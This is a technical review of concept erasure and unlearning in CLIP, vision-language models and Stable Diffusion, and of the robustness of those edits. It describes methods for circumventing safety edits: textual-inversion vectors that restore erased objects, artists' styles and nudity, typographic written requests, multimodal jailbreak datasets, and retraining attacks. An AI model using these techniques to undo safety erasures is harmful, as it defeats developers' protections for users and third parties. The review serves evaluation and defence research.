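# Robustness of concept erasure in multimodal models to adversarial, typographic and out-of-distribution images

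## Concept erasure and the three kinds of image that test it

Concept erasure is an edit to a trained machine-learning model that suppresses one concept and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour intact. The concept may be an object, an artist's style, a private person's face or a category such as nudity. Developers use concept erasure because retraining the model without the unwanted data is too expensive to repeat for every deletion request. In models that answer in text, it is usually called unlearning.

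Developers mostly make and check these edits with ordinary inputs (clean photographs, or plain prompts that name the concept). A model in use also receives images that somebody has altered, images with writing in them, and images in a style that the edit never covered. As a running example, suppose a developer wants to erase the concept of a beagle from a model without changing how it handles other dogs. The edited model's response to an unusual picture of a beagle depends a good deal on where in the model the edit was made.

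### The models, and where an edit can go

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a pair of encoders. One turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), the other does the same for a text, and both vectors lie in one shared space. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes training on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairs, a measure of how nearly two vectors point the same way, and lowers it for the N² − N mismatched ones. To classify a photograph, a user writes one short text per candidate label ("A photo of a beagle", "A photo of a poodle") and compares each with the image. With $v$ for the image vector, $t_k$ for the vector of label $k$ and $\tau$ for a scaling constant, the probability of label $k$ is

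$$p(k \mid \text{image}) = \frac{\exp(\cos(v, t_k)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(v, t_j)/\tau)}$$

An edit can break the match between beagle photographs and the word "beagle" by changing either the image encoder, which moves the photographs' vectors, or the text encoder, which moves the word's vector. An edit to the text encoder leaves the image vectors unchanged, so it does not affect a larger system that uses only the image encoder. The formula also matters for testing because it makes CLIP always pick a label from the list it receives. *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models* (2025), which removes fine-grained classes from CLIP while trying to keep the coarse ones, notes that a short list of labels can itself affect how much a model seems to have forgotten.

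A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. It has a vision encoder, often CLIP's, followed by a connector and a language model. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares three connector designs. LLaVA-1.5 passes CLIP's features through a small two-layer network that turns them into vectors like those the language model uses for words. InstructBLIP compresses any image into 32 such vectors. IDEFICS adds layers throughout the language model to look up image features.

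Balaji and colleagues edit the vision encoder, the connector, the language model, or the last two together, and freeze everything else. If they edit only the vision encoder, the language model can still describe beagles when a user types the breed's name. Editing only the language model leaves the features of a beagle photograph intact when they reach it, so the suppression has to happen there. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MMUnlearning*, say that unlearning is harder in multimodal models than in text-only ones partly because visual features, language representations and the links between them may each encode the same concept.

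A text-to-image diffusion model works in the other direction. Most erasure research uses Stable Diffusion, whose parts Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, set out. A text encoder, typically CLIP's, turns the prompt into vectors. A denoising network starts from random noise in a compressed "latent" space and removes a little of it at each step, consulting the prompt through cross-attention layers. A decoder then expands the result into pixels. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, with the prompt $c$ and with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and exaggerates the difference:

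$$\tilde{\Phi}(z_t, c) = \Phi(z_t, \varnothing) + \alpha\,[\Phi(z_t, c) - \Phi(z_t, \varnothing)], \quad \alpha > 1$$

This is classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the prompt's influence on the image. An edit can change the text encoder, the cross-attention layers, the rest of the denoiser, or the guidance rule itself. Newer generators differ in architecture and training. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) notes that developers designed most erasure methods for the older Stable Diffusion models, and that models trained by flow matching, a more recent scheme, need adapted methods.

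The normal input is a prompt, but images can also be used. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) studies two ways of doing this. Textual inversion searches for a new word vector that makes the model reproduce a set of reference photographs. Latent inversion runs the denoising steps backwards from a photograph to the noisy latent that would have produced it, then restarts generation from that latent. Image editors routinely use latent inversion. Images can also enter through inpainting, where the model fills a masked part of a photograph. None of these methods needs the word "beagle", and an inverted latent reaches the denoiser without passing through the text encoder.

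### What an edit optimises

Most edits that involve training balance two demands. The forget set $D_f$ holds the examples that the model should stop handling, here beagle photographs with their captions. The retain set $D_r$ holds examples on which nothing should change, such as other breeds and ordinary objects. Sarwar, Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, write the general objective for the model's weights $\theta$ as

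$$\min_\theta \; \left[\, L_f(\theta) + \lambda\, L_r(\theta) \,\right]$$

in which $L_f$, the forget term, is a loss computed on the forget set, $L_r$, the retain term, is a loss computed on the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets the price of side effects. The forget term varies with the model. For CLIP it can penalise any similarity between a beagle photograph and the word "beagle" above a chosen threshold. For an image generator it can train the denoiser to predict, when the prompt contains "beagle", the noise it would have predicted for "dog". For a model that answers in text, the plainest version is gradient ascent, which makes the original answers less and less probable. Balaji and colleagues add a term that rewards a fixed refusal, so their edited models learn to decline as well as to forget, and a later refusal could come from either lesson.

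The retain term is essential. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, gradient ascent alone cut a composite score for the model's remaining abilities from 0.421 to 0.066, but with a retain term added, the score was 0.400. Methods still differ widely in how much they damage other knowledge. *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks* (2025) used four methods to remove dog breeds, car models and flower species from CLIP. SalUn brought accuracy on the targets to zero but scored 0.36 for knowledge lost elsewhere, while SSD left target accuracy at 0.024 and scored 0.028 for the loss. A very narrow edit can also do well on clean inputs. *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2024) changed one layer of CLIP and cut accuracy on chosen celebrities from 73% to zero, while accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of object photographs, stayed near 60%.

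The objective covers only the examples in the two sets, and the images it omits matter more for robustness. If $D_f$ contains only photographs, no term covers a drawing of a beagle, so any effect the edit has on drawings comes from generalisation.

Kim and Qi sort the methods into three families, and *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses much the same division:

- Fine-tuning adjusts weights step by step to reduce a loss such as the one above.
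- Closed-form editing computes the new weights directly, usually as the solution of a least-squares problem that maps the vector for "beagle" to the output for "dog".
- Run-time suppression leaves the weights alone and intervenes while the model works, by changing the guidance, the prompt vectors or the internal activations.

One tool for editing activations is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites them as a small number of active features, many of which are interpretable. An operator can then switch off the features that respond to beagles. This leaves the original weights unchanged, so the protection lasts only while the intervention runs.

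### Noise, writing and drawings

The first test adds an adversarial perturbation to an image of the erased concept, such as a photograph of a beagle that the edited model no longer names. The perturbation is a change to the pixels that people can notice little or not at all, chosen by an optimisation procedure to shift the model's output. The tester fixes a budget in advance, commonly a limit on how much any single pixel's value may change. Chen and colleagues include a demanding version, in which one perturbation computed on some images has to work on others not used to compute it. Random noise is a different test because it is not optimised to produce the erased answer.

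The typographic test puts text into the picture, either as a misleading label or as a written request. *QuISE* (2026), a paper on defences, traces the work on labels to the 2021 finding that a misleading label could override what a picture showed when CLIP classified it. For example, if "beagle" is written on a photograph of a teapot, CLIP may match the picture with the breed. In the other line of work, the picture contains a request such as "List the features of a beagle", which reaches a vision-language model through its vision encoder instead of its text input. The request does not compete with other visual evidence, as a misleading label does, and it tests whether suppression learned on typed questions extends to the same question shown as an image.

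The distinction affects what counts as recovery. If the word "beagle" appears in the image and the model answers "beagle", it may only have read the word. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem in their written-request test, where the image contains the question but not the answer. An attempt succeeds only if the reply contains the forgotten fact.

The pencil drawing shows a beagle but differs from the photographs used for the edit, a difference researchers call distribution shift. An ordinary user could supply such an image without trying to trick the model. In a comparable test, Chen and colleagues replace each image with one that looks different but supports the same answer, and they grade the replacements by how close they are to the original. Such tests assume that the developer wanted the edit to cover images like the drawing, which is not always so. One experiment in *Targeted Forgetting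 of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (2025) removes a single visual style of a class and aims to keep the others. In that case, a model that still recognised the drawing might be working as intended.

### Access, success and the model that never learned

An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights and gradients and use them to compute a perturbation against that model. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Balaji and colleagues assume black-box access and call their attacker one of the weakest practical adversaries in the field, since a written request in an image needs no optimisation. Weng and colleagues use the term "black-box" differently. In their tests, the attacker prepares a word vector or latent on an unedited model of the same architecture, then feeds it to the edited one. This requires no gradients from the edited model, but its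 interface must accept input other than text.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that a judge counts as restoring the suppressed behaviour, so it depends heavily on the judge. Balaji and colleagues use two judges. The simpler one searches for 28 stock refusal phrases and counts any reply without one as a success, even if the text is broken and repetitive. The other uses a safety classifier to decide whether the reply is harmful. On the same set of LLaVA replies, the first gave a rate of 40.3% and the second 13.9%. For image generators, Weng and colleagues run an object detector and report the percentage of generated images in which it finds the erased concept.

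A raw rate also needs a baseline, because an edited model may sometimes fail on clean inputs. Chen and colleagues therefore define recovery as accuracy on forgotten questions under attack minus accuracy without the attack. They also report the change in accuracy on unrelated questions.

Another reference point is the retain-only model, which is trained on the retain set but never on the forget set, and so shows how a model behaves when it hasn't learned the concept. Such a model might call the pencil drawing "a hound", and might well answer "beagle" to a picture with that word on it, so either reply from an edited model would prove little about whether the concept was erased. Formal definitions of unlearning require the edited model to behave like the retain-only model, up to a small tolerance. Training a retain-only model the size of CLIP is usually infeasible, so benchmarks instead fine-tune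 a model on new facts and then have it unlearn some of them.

The comparison can reveal weaknesses in the metrics. On Chen and colleagues' composite score for forgetting, the model that had learned everything scored 0.687 and the retain-only model scored 0.696, a difference too small to distinguish them with any confidence. Gradient ascent with a retain term scored 0.781, well above the retain-only model, even though that model had nothing to forget.

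### Suppressed or gone?

An edited model that passes every clean test may still be able to generate the erased concept. It may no longer name beagles in photographs, and may produce some other picture when asked to draw one. But as Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, an image generator produces a coherent picture even from a random string of letters, so a coherent picture without a dog has two possible explanations. The edit may have steered generation away from the concept and left the underlying ability in place, which they call guidance-based avoidance. A suitable input could then bring the beagle back. Or the edit may have made images of the concept improbable however generation proceeds, which they call destruction-based removal. Such an input should then fail, though the model may also become worse at drawing similar breeds.

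Researchers disagree about whether suppressing a concept on the tested inputs means that it is gone from the model. Those who treat erasure as general protection expect a change in the model's representations to carry over to untested inputs. Safe-CLIP, a version of CLIP retrained to move unsafe content towards safe content, relies on this expectation. Sceptics hold that most edits suppress a concept only on the inputs used to make them and leave it in the model. Others accept much of the sceptics' evidence but blame the training, and think an edit can hold if its training includes difficult inputs.

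## The view that erasing a concept protects a model across inputs

The case for erasure as a safety measure starts from the fact that multimodal systems share parts. The same CLIP encoders are used in image search, Stable Diffusion and LLaVA. If a developer removes a concept from a part that every input passes through, the edit should affect photographs, drawings and altered photographs of the concept, even if the developer foresaw only the photographs. A filter that looks for known bad prompts or images does not cover unforeseen inputs in this way.

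Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023), in *Safe-CLIP*, add two practical arguments. Anyone who runs an image generator from its source code can delete a filter or a guidance rule, but an edit to the weights stays with the model. Cleaning the training data instead is expensive and, in their tests, achieved little. They gave unsafe text queries to a CLIP model trained on DataComp-1B, a dataset whose makers had filtered out unsafe content. The model ranked a nude or pornographic image first for 55.6% of the queries, compared with 57.1% for the original CLIP.

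Researchers have acted on this argument by editing both of CLIP's encoders, by suppressing features inside a vision encoder, and by editing only the language model that receives those features.

### Moving unsafe content to a safe place

Safe-CLIP targets content that is not safe for work (NSFW), a broad class that covers violence, hate and drug use as well as nudity. Poppi and colleagues write what they want from the edited text encoder as

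$$\mathcal{T}(t^\star) \approx \mathcal{T}(c(t^\star)) \approx \mathcal{T}_0(c(t^\star))$$

Here $t^\star$ is an unsafe sentence, $c(t^\star)$ is the same sentence without its unsafe content, $\mathcal{T}_0$ is the original encoder and $\mathcal{T}$ is the edited one. The first half of the condition makes the encoder ignore the unsafe content. The second half keeps the cleaned sentence's vector where it was, so that Stable Diffusion, which was trained on the original vectors, can use the edited encoder without further training. A matching condition applies to the image encoder.

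Training towards this condition requires matched examples. No suitable dataset existed, so Poppi and colleagues built one, ViSU, with about 165,000 sets of four items: a safe caption, its photograph, an unsafe caption with a related meaning, and a matching image. The safe captions and photographs came from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. A language model tuned for the purpose rewrote each caption to add unsafe content from one of twenty categories. An image generator then produced an image from each new caption, so every unsafe image in the training data was synthetic.

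The fine-tuning uses two copies of CLIP, one frozen and one that changes, and four losses. Two of them redirect unsafe content. The first works like CLIP's original training, except that it matches each unsafe caption with the safe photograph, and each unsafe image with the safe caption, while pushing away the other items in the batch. The second pulls each unsafe item towards its safe counterpart of the same kind, where $\mathcal{V}$ is the image encoder and $v^\star$ an unsafe image:

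$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\cos(\mathcal{T}(t_i^\star), \mathcal{T}_0(t_i)) + \cos(\mathcal{V}(v_i^\star), \mathcal{V}_0(v_i))\right]$$

If beagles were the unwanted content, training would move the vector of a picture of a beagle by a fireplace towards that of a similar picture without the dog. The other two losses preserve the rest of the space. One keeps the vectors of safe captions and photographs close to their original values, and the other keeps each safe caption matched with its own photograph.

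Poppi and colleagues say that Safe-CLIP works only on a model that has already learned the unwanted content, so they advise against removing all unsafe material before training. Safe-CLIP aims to send an unsafe picture to a chosen safe neighbour, whereas a retain-only model might place it almost anywhere.

To test retrieval, Poppi and colleagues mixed safe and unsafe items from ViSU in one collection and counted how often an unsafe query brought up its safe counterpart first. The rate rose from 2.0% to 8.0% for unsafe captions and from 4.5% to 19.1% for unsafe images. These rates are low partly because only one item among thousands counted as correct.

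They then tested real images from three sources: NudeNet, a set of nude images; pornographic images from the web; and SMID, a database whose unsafe pictures show harm and discrimination, among other things. With unsafe captions as queries, the share of first results that were unsafe fell from 57.1% to 8.4% on NudeNet and from 47.8% to 16.7% on SMID. The edit had less effect when the images were the queries. The share of unsafe captions returned fell from 65.6% to 28.8% on NudeNet, and only from 41.4% to 34.5% on SMID. Part of the difference may arise because the captions came from ViSU, like those used in training, whereas the images were real and the image encoder had trained on synthetic unsafe images.

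Similarly, when Poppi and colleagues put the edited text encoder into Stable Diffusion 1.4, the protection carried over to prompts from outside ViSU but was much weaker. With unsafe prompts from ViSU, the share of generated images that two classifiers flagged fell from 26.2% to 3.6%. With I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts written by users of image generators, it fell from 35.7% to 22.2%.

The edited image encoder also made LLaVA's output safer. When asked to describe the real images, LLaVA produced unsafe text for 62.6% of the NudeNet set with the original encoder and 26.7% with the edited one. For LLaVA 1.6, a later version, the rate fell from 66.4% to 10.0%. The fine-tuning used neither LLaVA nor Stable Diffusion, so these results are good evidence that one edit to a shared encoder can make several systems safer. Poppi and colleagues still say that the method is not guaranteed to work, and they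 publish examples of failure. They propose a larger and more varied training set as a remedy.

### The price in other abilities

Damage from editing a shared encoder also affects every system that uses it. *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi et al., 2025) measured this damage with zero-shot classification, in which CLIP labels images from a dataset without any training on it. Average accuracy across eleven datasets was 74.3% for the original CLIP and 52.2% for Safe-CLIP.

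They blame the redirection. Safe-CLIP's contrastive loss treats every other safe caption in a batch as a wrong answer, including captions that would suit the unsafe image just as well. Many of ViSU's pairs are also poor matches. In one, the unsafe caption describes a man stealing from a cash register and the safe one describes a snowboarder in the air. Pulling the unsafe caption's embedding towards the safe one's moves it unnecessarily far and distorts the embedding space around it.

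SafeR-CLIP keeps the preservation losses and changes the redirection. For each unsafe caption, it uses the original CLIP text encoder to find the most similar safe caption in the whole dataset, $\hat{t}_i$, and takes that caption and its photograph as the new target. It also replaces the batch of wrong answers with a single one, the unsafe caption itself. For the image encoder, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \log\left(1 + e^{\,a_i - b_i}\right)$$

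where $a_i$ is the unsafe image's cosine similarity to its own caption and $b_i$ is its similarity to the safe caption $\hat{t}_i$. The original text encoder supplies the vectors of both captions. The loss shrinks as the image gets closer to the safe caption than to its own. Training starts with the pairs whose captions are most alike and adds harder ones later. The new loss raised average accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4%, the nearest-caption targets raised it to 58.6%, and the gradual schedule brought it to 60.2%, a recovery of 8.0 points in all.

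Yousaf and colleagues retrained Safe-CLIP to compare the models under the same conditions. They also included a version of CLIP tuned only on the safe half of ViSU. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Zero-shot accuracy (higher is better) | Unsafe caption finds its safe image (higher is better) | Unsafe images generated from I2P prompts (lower is better) | Unsafe LLaVA descriptions of NudeNet images (lower is better) |
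|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.3 | 2.8 | 37.1 | 75.5 |
| CLIP tuned on safe data only | 67.3 | 2.0 | 34.4 | 66.8 |
| Safe-CLIP | 52.2 | 14.5 | 16.1 | 31.5 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 60.2 | 27.9 | 16.0 | 25.4 |

SafeR-CLIP is more accurate than Safe-CLIP and at least as safe on these measures, but it is still 14.1 points less accurate than the original CLIP. Fine-tuning on safe data alone lowered accuracy by 7.0 points, which suggests that about half of the remaining loss comes from fine-tuning on this dataset and the rest from redirection. On SigLIP, a newer model of the same type, average accuracy was 83.8% before editing, 71.3% with Safe-CLIP's method and 76.6% with SafeR-CLIP's.

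Absolute rates from the two papers are hard to compare. With the pornographic web images as queries, Poppi and colleagues found that the original CLIP returned unsafe text 57.4% of the time. Yousaf and colleagues report 91.6% for the same model and say they followed the same procedure. The differences between models within each paper are more informative.

Some of the damage may come from redirecting images that were already harmless. When Poppi and colleagues asked twenty people to check the supposedly unsafe items in 1,000 ViSU sets, they judged 89.6% of the captions unsafe but only 73.2% of the images. *ShieldCLIP* (2026), from the group behind Safe-CLIP, addresses this by redirecting a generated image or caption only if it is labeled unsafe. It preserves the other generated items and the real photographs.

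### Erasing single classes and features

Developers often want to remove something much narrower than all unsafe content. *CLIPErase* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) removes single classes of object from CLIP. Its forget term lowers the similarity between images of the unwanted class and their captions. Two other terms keep the remaining image-caption pairs matched and the model's outputs on them close to the original. Unlike Safe-CLIP, the method does not steer the unwanted images toward a target representation.

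On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 86.08% to zero. Accuracy on the other classes rose from 72.85% to 90.99%, so the edit also changed abilities that it should not have affected. Yang and colleagues then put the edited CLIP text encoder into Stable Diffusion, without retraining the generator, and gave it 50 captions for each erased object. The edit again carried over to the generator. An object detector found an apple in 2% of the images, down from 100%, and a bicycle in 8%, down from 90%.

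These methods all depend on a set of examples, and the edit may miss whatever the set leaves out. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) describes a way to edit CLIP without examples. It splits the model's weight matrices into components called singular vectors and has a language model rate how strongly each one relates to seven categories of unsafe content. It then sets the strongly related components to zero and reverses the moderately related ones. If the ratings are right, the edit should apply to any image that activates those components, whatever it looks like.

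In *SAUCE*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2025) look for the concept in activations instead of weights. They attach a sparse autoencoder to the second-to-last layer of a vision-language model's vision encoder and train it on ImageNet with the rest of the model frozen. For LLaVA-1.5, the autoencoder expands 1,024 values into 65,536 features. One feature responds to trains, for example, and another to violins.

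To find the features for a concept, Li and colleagues compare images that contain it, $D_c$, with images that do not, $D_{nc}$. They score each feature $i$ as

$$S_i = \frac{\mu_i(D_c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(D_c) + \delta} - \frac{\mu_i(D_{nc})}{\sum_j \mu_j(D_{nc}) + \delta}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the feature's average activation on a set and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A high score means that the feature takes up a larger share of the total activation when the concept is present. While the model runs, SAUCE multiplies the top-scoring features by −0.5, which goes beyond switching them off, then converts the result back into ordinary activations and passes it to the next layer.

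Li and colleagues tested SAUCE on 60 concepts, from cats and basketball to colours, emotions and materials, using 200 images per concept to select the features and 50 for testing. They measured forgetting by asking the model for open-ended descriptions, which GPT-4o graded, and by asking yes-or-no questions about whether the concept was present. For objects and sports in LLaVA-1.5, SAUCE succeeded on 86.3% of the descriptions and 91.5% of the yes-or-no questions. The best scores among four fine-tuning methods were 74.6% and 79.7%. After SAUCE, the model kept 90.6% accuracy on other concepts of the same kind. For colours, emotions and materials, SAUCE scored 83.1% and 87.4% on forgetting, while fine-tuning scored at most 61.3% and 64.6%.

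Suppressing the bird features also changed the replies more selectively. LLaVA described a bird on a branch as a cat but still mentioned the leaves, whereas one of the fine-tuned models often refused to describe such pictures at all. The reply "cat" counts as forgetting even though it is false, so a high score here doesn't mean the model has become more accurate about what remains in the picture.

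In another experiment relevant to the argument from shared parts, Li and colleagues moved the autoencoder, without retraining it, from the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 to the 13-billion-parameter version, which has the same vision encoder. The suppression carried over to the larger model, where forgetting fell by only about two points, but not to a LLaVA-1.6 model whose encoder takes images at higher resolution. There, the two scores dropped to 59.0% and 63.2%, and the model scored 40.7% on a general benchmark, less than half the LLaVA-1.5 score.

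### Which images the encoder edits faced

Four of these studies, Safe-CLIP, SafeR-CLIP, CLIPErase and SAUCE, report no test with an optimised perturbation or with writing in the image. Two of them report other kinds of robustness test. Li and colleagues tested SAUCE by translating the questions into Chinese and compressing the model's weights to four bits, both known ways of recovering knowledge from edited language models, but they didn't change the images. SAUCE's score on yes-or-no questions fell by about 5%, while two of the fine-tuning methods lost more than 10%. In the CLIPErase study, Yang and colleagues use "robustness" to mean the ability to forget more classes at once, and they raised the share of forgotten classes from 3% to 30%.

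Distribution shift played a larger part in the tests. Both CLIP safety edits were trained on synthetic images and tested on real ones, and Yousaf and colleagues also used NSFW-Caps, a benchmark that includes objects outside the training data. Their eleven classification datasets include sketches, paintings and photographs that ordinary classifiers get wrong. These images show harmless things, so they test what the edit left intact and give little evidence of whether the erased content stays suppressed. SAUCE's object images came from ImageNet's validation set and so closely resembled the autoencoder's training data. CLIPErase's test images came from the same datasets as its training images.

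The argument assumes that every picture of a concept maps to the part of the representation that the edit changed. An ordinary photograph of a beagle probably does, but an adversarial perturbation is designed to change the encoder's output and could move the picture to a part that the edit did not change. The redirection losses don't rule this out, so tests with optimised images would matter.

### Unlearning in text alone

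The claim that unlearning in text also protects a vision-language model against harmful images comes from *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024). They reason that every input has to pass through the language model, so teaching it not to continue a harmful exchange should work whether the harm arrives as words or as a picture. A developer might therefore not need images for the edit. Text is also far easier to collect than harmful combinations of text and images, which multiply with every new type of input.

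Their edit changes only the language model in LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6. Its loss combines gradient ascent on harmful answers, ordinary training towards a refusal, and a penalty for departing from the original model's answers to normal questions. The harmful examples came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a text-only question-and-answer dataset, and the normal ones from TruthfulQA. For comparison, they ran the same kind of unlearning with images from FigStep, a small dataset of harmful requests rendered as pictures of text. They also trained models to refuse, without the gradient ascent, on FigStep or on JailBreakV, a broader collection of attacks that combine images and text.

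The test images came from two attack datasets, Jailbreak in Pieces and a held-out portion of JailBreakV. The table gives the share of LLaVA-1.5's replies that a safety classifier judged harmful.

| Training | Jailbreak in Pieces | JailBreakV (held out) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 75.7% | 37.5% | – |
| Unlearning on text | 7.5% | 1.8% | 2.2 hours |
| Unlearning on FigStep | 28.5% | 21.0% | 14.7 hours |
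| Refusal training on FigStep | 61.1% | 38.2% | 13.7 hours |
| Refusal training on JailBreakV | 7.9% | 6.8% | 14.3 hours |

In LLaVA-1.6, unlearning on text cut one rate from 54.9% to 2.1% and the other from 40.7% to 1.6%. Accuracy on ordinary image questions hardly changed in either model, but the score that a model of human preferences gave LLaVA-1.5's answers to TruthfulQA test questions fell from 0.49 to 0.31.

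Chakraborty and colleagues show that training on text alone can be enough to change how a model responds to many harmful images, in about a sixth of the training time. Their comparison does not support their broader conclusion that adding images to the training brings no benefit, because the text dataset covered many kinds of harm while FigStep was small and contained only pictures of writing. They attribute FigStep's weaker results to its poor coverage. Against Jailbreak in Pieces, refusal training on the broader JailBreakV did nearly as well as unlearning on text. The fairest comparison would have been unlearning on JailBreakV, which they do not report.

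This unlearning also suppresses something different from the encoder edits. In one published example, the unlearned model correctly named the drug equipment in a picture but declined to help with the request. Suppressing only the assistance would not be enough for a developer who wanted a model to stop identifying a private person or a beagle.

Unlike the four encoder studies, this one included images with writing in them. Three volunteers, who did not know which model had produced which reply, judged a sample that included FigStep. They rated 53.8% of the original LLaVA-1.5's replies harmful, compared with 5.7% after unlearning on text alone and 4.6% for the model trained on FigStep itself. The volunteers' ratings matter because the automatic classifier sometimes counted a reply as harmful when the model had only transcribed the text in the image. Balaji and colleagues have since found that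 written requests can still get past plain text-based unlearning.

The study probably also included optimised images, since Chakraborty and colleagues list Jailbreak in Pieces among the attacks that compute their images with gradients. They used that dataset unchanged and do not report optimising any images against the unlearned model. Because they did not change the vision encoder, each image produced the same features as before unlearning, but the language model mostly refused. An attacker with white-box access to the unlearned model could search for images that make it comply, which would be a harder test.

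## The view that erasure hides a concept without removing it

Unlearning in text changed LLaVA's replies but left its image features unchanged. Sceptics think most concept erasure similarly leaves the concept in place, whichever part of the model it edits. They base this on how developers train edits and how models store concepts.

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a fine-tuning method from 2023, shows how little an edit's training may cover. Classifier-free guidance pushes a picture towards its prompt. ESD trains the denoiser to push the other way when the prompt names the unwanted concept. If $c$ is the prompt "beagle", $\Phi$ the original network, $\Phi'$ the edited one and $\eta$ the strength of the edit, the training target is

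$$\Phi'(z_t, c) \leftarrow \Phi(z_t, \varnothing) - \eta\,[\Phi(z_t, c) - \Phi(z_t, \varnothing)]$$

This sets the output only for the prompt vector $c$. Another vector that used to produce beagles may still do so, unless the training happens to affect it too.

Models also tend to store a concept in several places, and Chen and colleagues argue that it can resurface from any place an edit misses. In a vision-language model, the image features may separate beagles from other hounds, while the language model holds the breed's name and facts about it. An edit that breaks the link between the two stops the model from naming a beagle in a photograph but leaves the features and facts intact. A hint in the question might be enough to reconnect them.

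Tests on clean images can completely miss a concept that erasure has hidden but not removed. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) points out that deleting a classifier's output for one class reduces accuracy on that class to zero but leaves every hidden layer unchanged. Researchers have looked for such remnants with altered images and inside unlearned models, but the first strong evidence came from altered word vectors.

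### Word vectors that bring a concept back

In 2023, a group at New York University tested all seven erasure methods then published for Stable Diffusion. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*, suspected that the methods were filtering inputs: they blocked the concept's name and similar prompts, and little else. To check, they kept the edited weights fixed and used textual inversion to fit a word vector $v$ to a few photographs of the erased concept:

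$$v^\ast = \arg\min_v \; \mathbb{E}_{z,\epsilon,t}\,\lVert \epsilon - \Phi'(z_t, v) \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise added to a photograph's latent $z$ to make $z_t$, so the search favors vectors that help the edited network predict that noise. It took 1,000 steps and used 6 to 30 photographs. The standard search failed against Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion, the two methods that change the guidance instead of the weights, so Pham and colleagues had to include the altered guidance in the objective.

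They then generated 500 images per concept, once with the concept's name and once with the learned vector, and had a classifier or a celebrity detector label them. The table gives the percentage labelled as the erased concept, averaged over ten objects and two film actors.

| Model | Objects, by name | Objects, by learned vector | Actors, by name | Actors, by learned vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
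| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 77.9 | – | 90.9 | – |
| ESD | 0.2 | 60.1 | 0.4 | 60.7 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 2.9 | 59.4 | 0.0 | 62.3 |
| Negative Prompt | 28.6 | 76.2 | 44.7 | 73.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | 23.0 | 79.5 | 5.0 | 72.3 |

ESD cut the rate for the English springer, a dog breed, from 93.6% to 0.2%, and the learned vector raised it to 48.2%. After erasure with ESD, the vector brought back golf balls in only 28.6% of images, compared with 94.2% for parachutes.

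Artistic styles returned too. Fifty people rated on a five-point scale how closely images matched an artist's style, and the average rose from 1.31 when the prompt used the artist's name to 3.85 when it used the learned vector. For nudity, a detector found an average of 26 exposed body parts in 4,703 images from the edited models, and 171 with the vector. The original model produced about 100. The search had tuned the vector on nude images, and the vector was attached to every prompt, so the higher count doesn't show that the edited models contained more information about nudity than the original.

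If the vector carries enough information from the photographs, textual inversion might teach the model a concept it no longer has. To test this, Pham and colleagues tried inversion on concepts that were probably absent from Stable Diffusion's training data. They also trained two small diffusion models on handwritten digits, omitting one digit from the training data of one model. In both experiments, inversion worked much worse when the model had not learned the concept. A Stable Diffusion trained without English springers would have been a closer control, but very expensive to train. The vectors found on edited models also produced the concept in the original model, which suggests that the edits had left parts of the original mapping from vectors to pictures in place. This fits what Lu and colleagues, Pham among them, later called guidance-based avoidance.

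Pham and colleagues concluded that erasure after training gives "a false sense of security", and they questioned whether it should be used for AI safety at all. Their results justify that conclusion for anyone who releases model weights. Whether erasure is useful for safety in other cases depends on who can access the model and how.

### Three tests on unlearned vision-language models

Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, asked the same question about models that answer in text. They applied 13 unlearning methods to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, to make it forget the faces of three public figures while still recognising seven others. Eight methods updated all the weights, three updated the vision encoder and two updated a selected part of the model. They tested the model on ordinary photographs, mainly by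 asking it to name the person shown.

Several edits failed before any attack. Gradient ascent stopped the model from naming the three people, but also from naming the other seven. Other edits failed when the question changed. RAZOR, which edits selected parts of the vision encoder, cut correct naming of the forgotten people to 6%. But when the question gave the name and asked whether it was right, the model said yes 93% of the time. The correct answer to every such question was "yes", so a model that tends to say yes would also score highly.

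Lin and colleagues then ran three families of tests:

- For context cues, they put a vague description before the question. For the football manager Alex Ferguson, it said that he was a veteran coach known for leading competitive teams.
- For the "in-distribution attack", they retrained the unlearned model on between 1% and 100% of the forgotten people's photographs, with the original model's answers as labels.
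- For the "out-of-distribution attack", they retrained it on up to 1,000 images from PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of everyday subjects.

The last test uses unfamiliar images only as training data, and the model still has to name people in ordinary photographs. The test therefore does not measure whether an edit holds when a user supplies a drawing, though its name could suggest that it does.

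The table shows how often the model named the forgotten people correctly, in percent, for six of the methods. The second column gives the same figure for the seven people it was meant to keep, before any attack.

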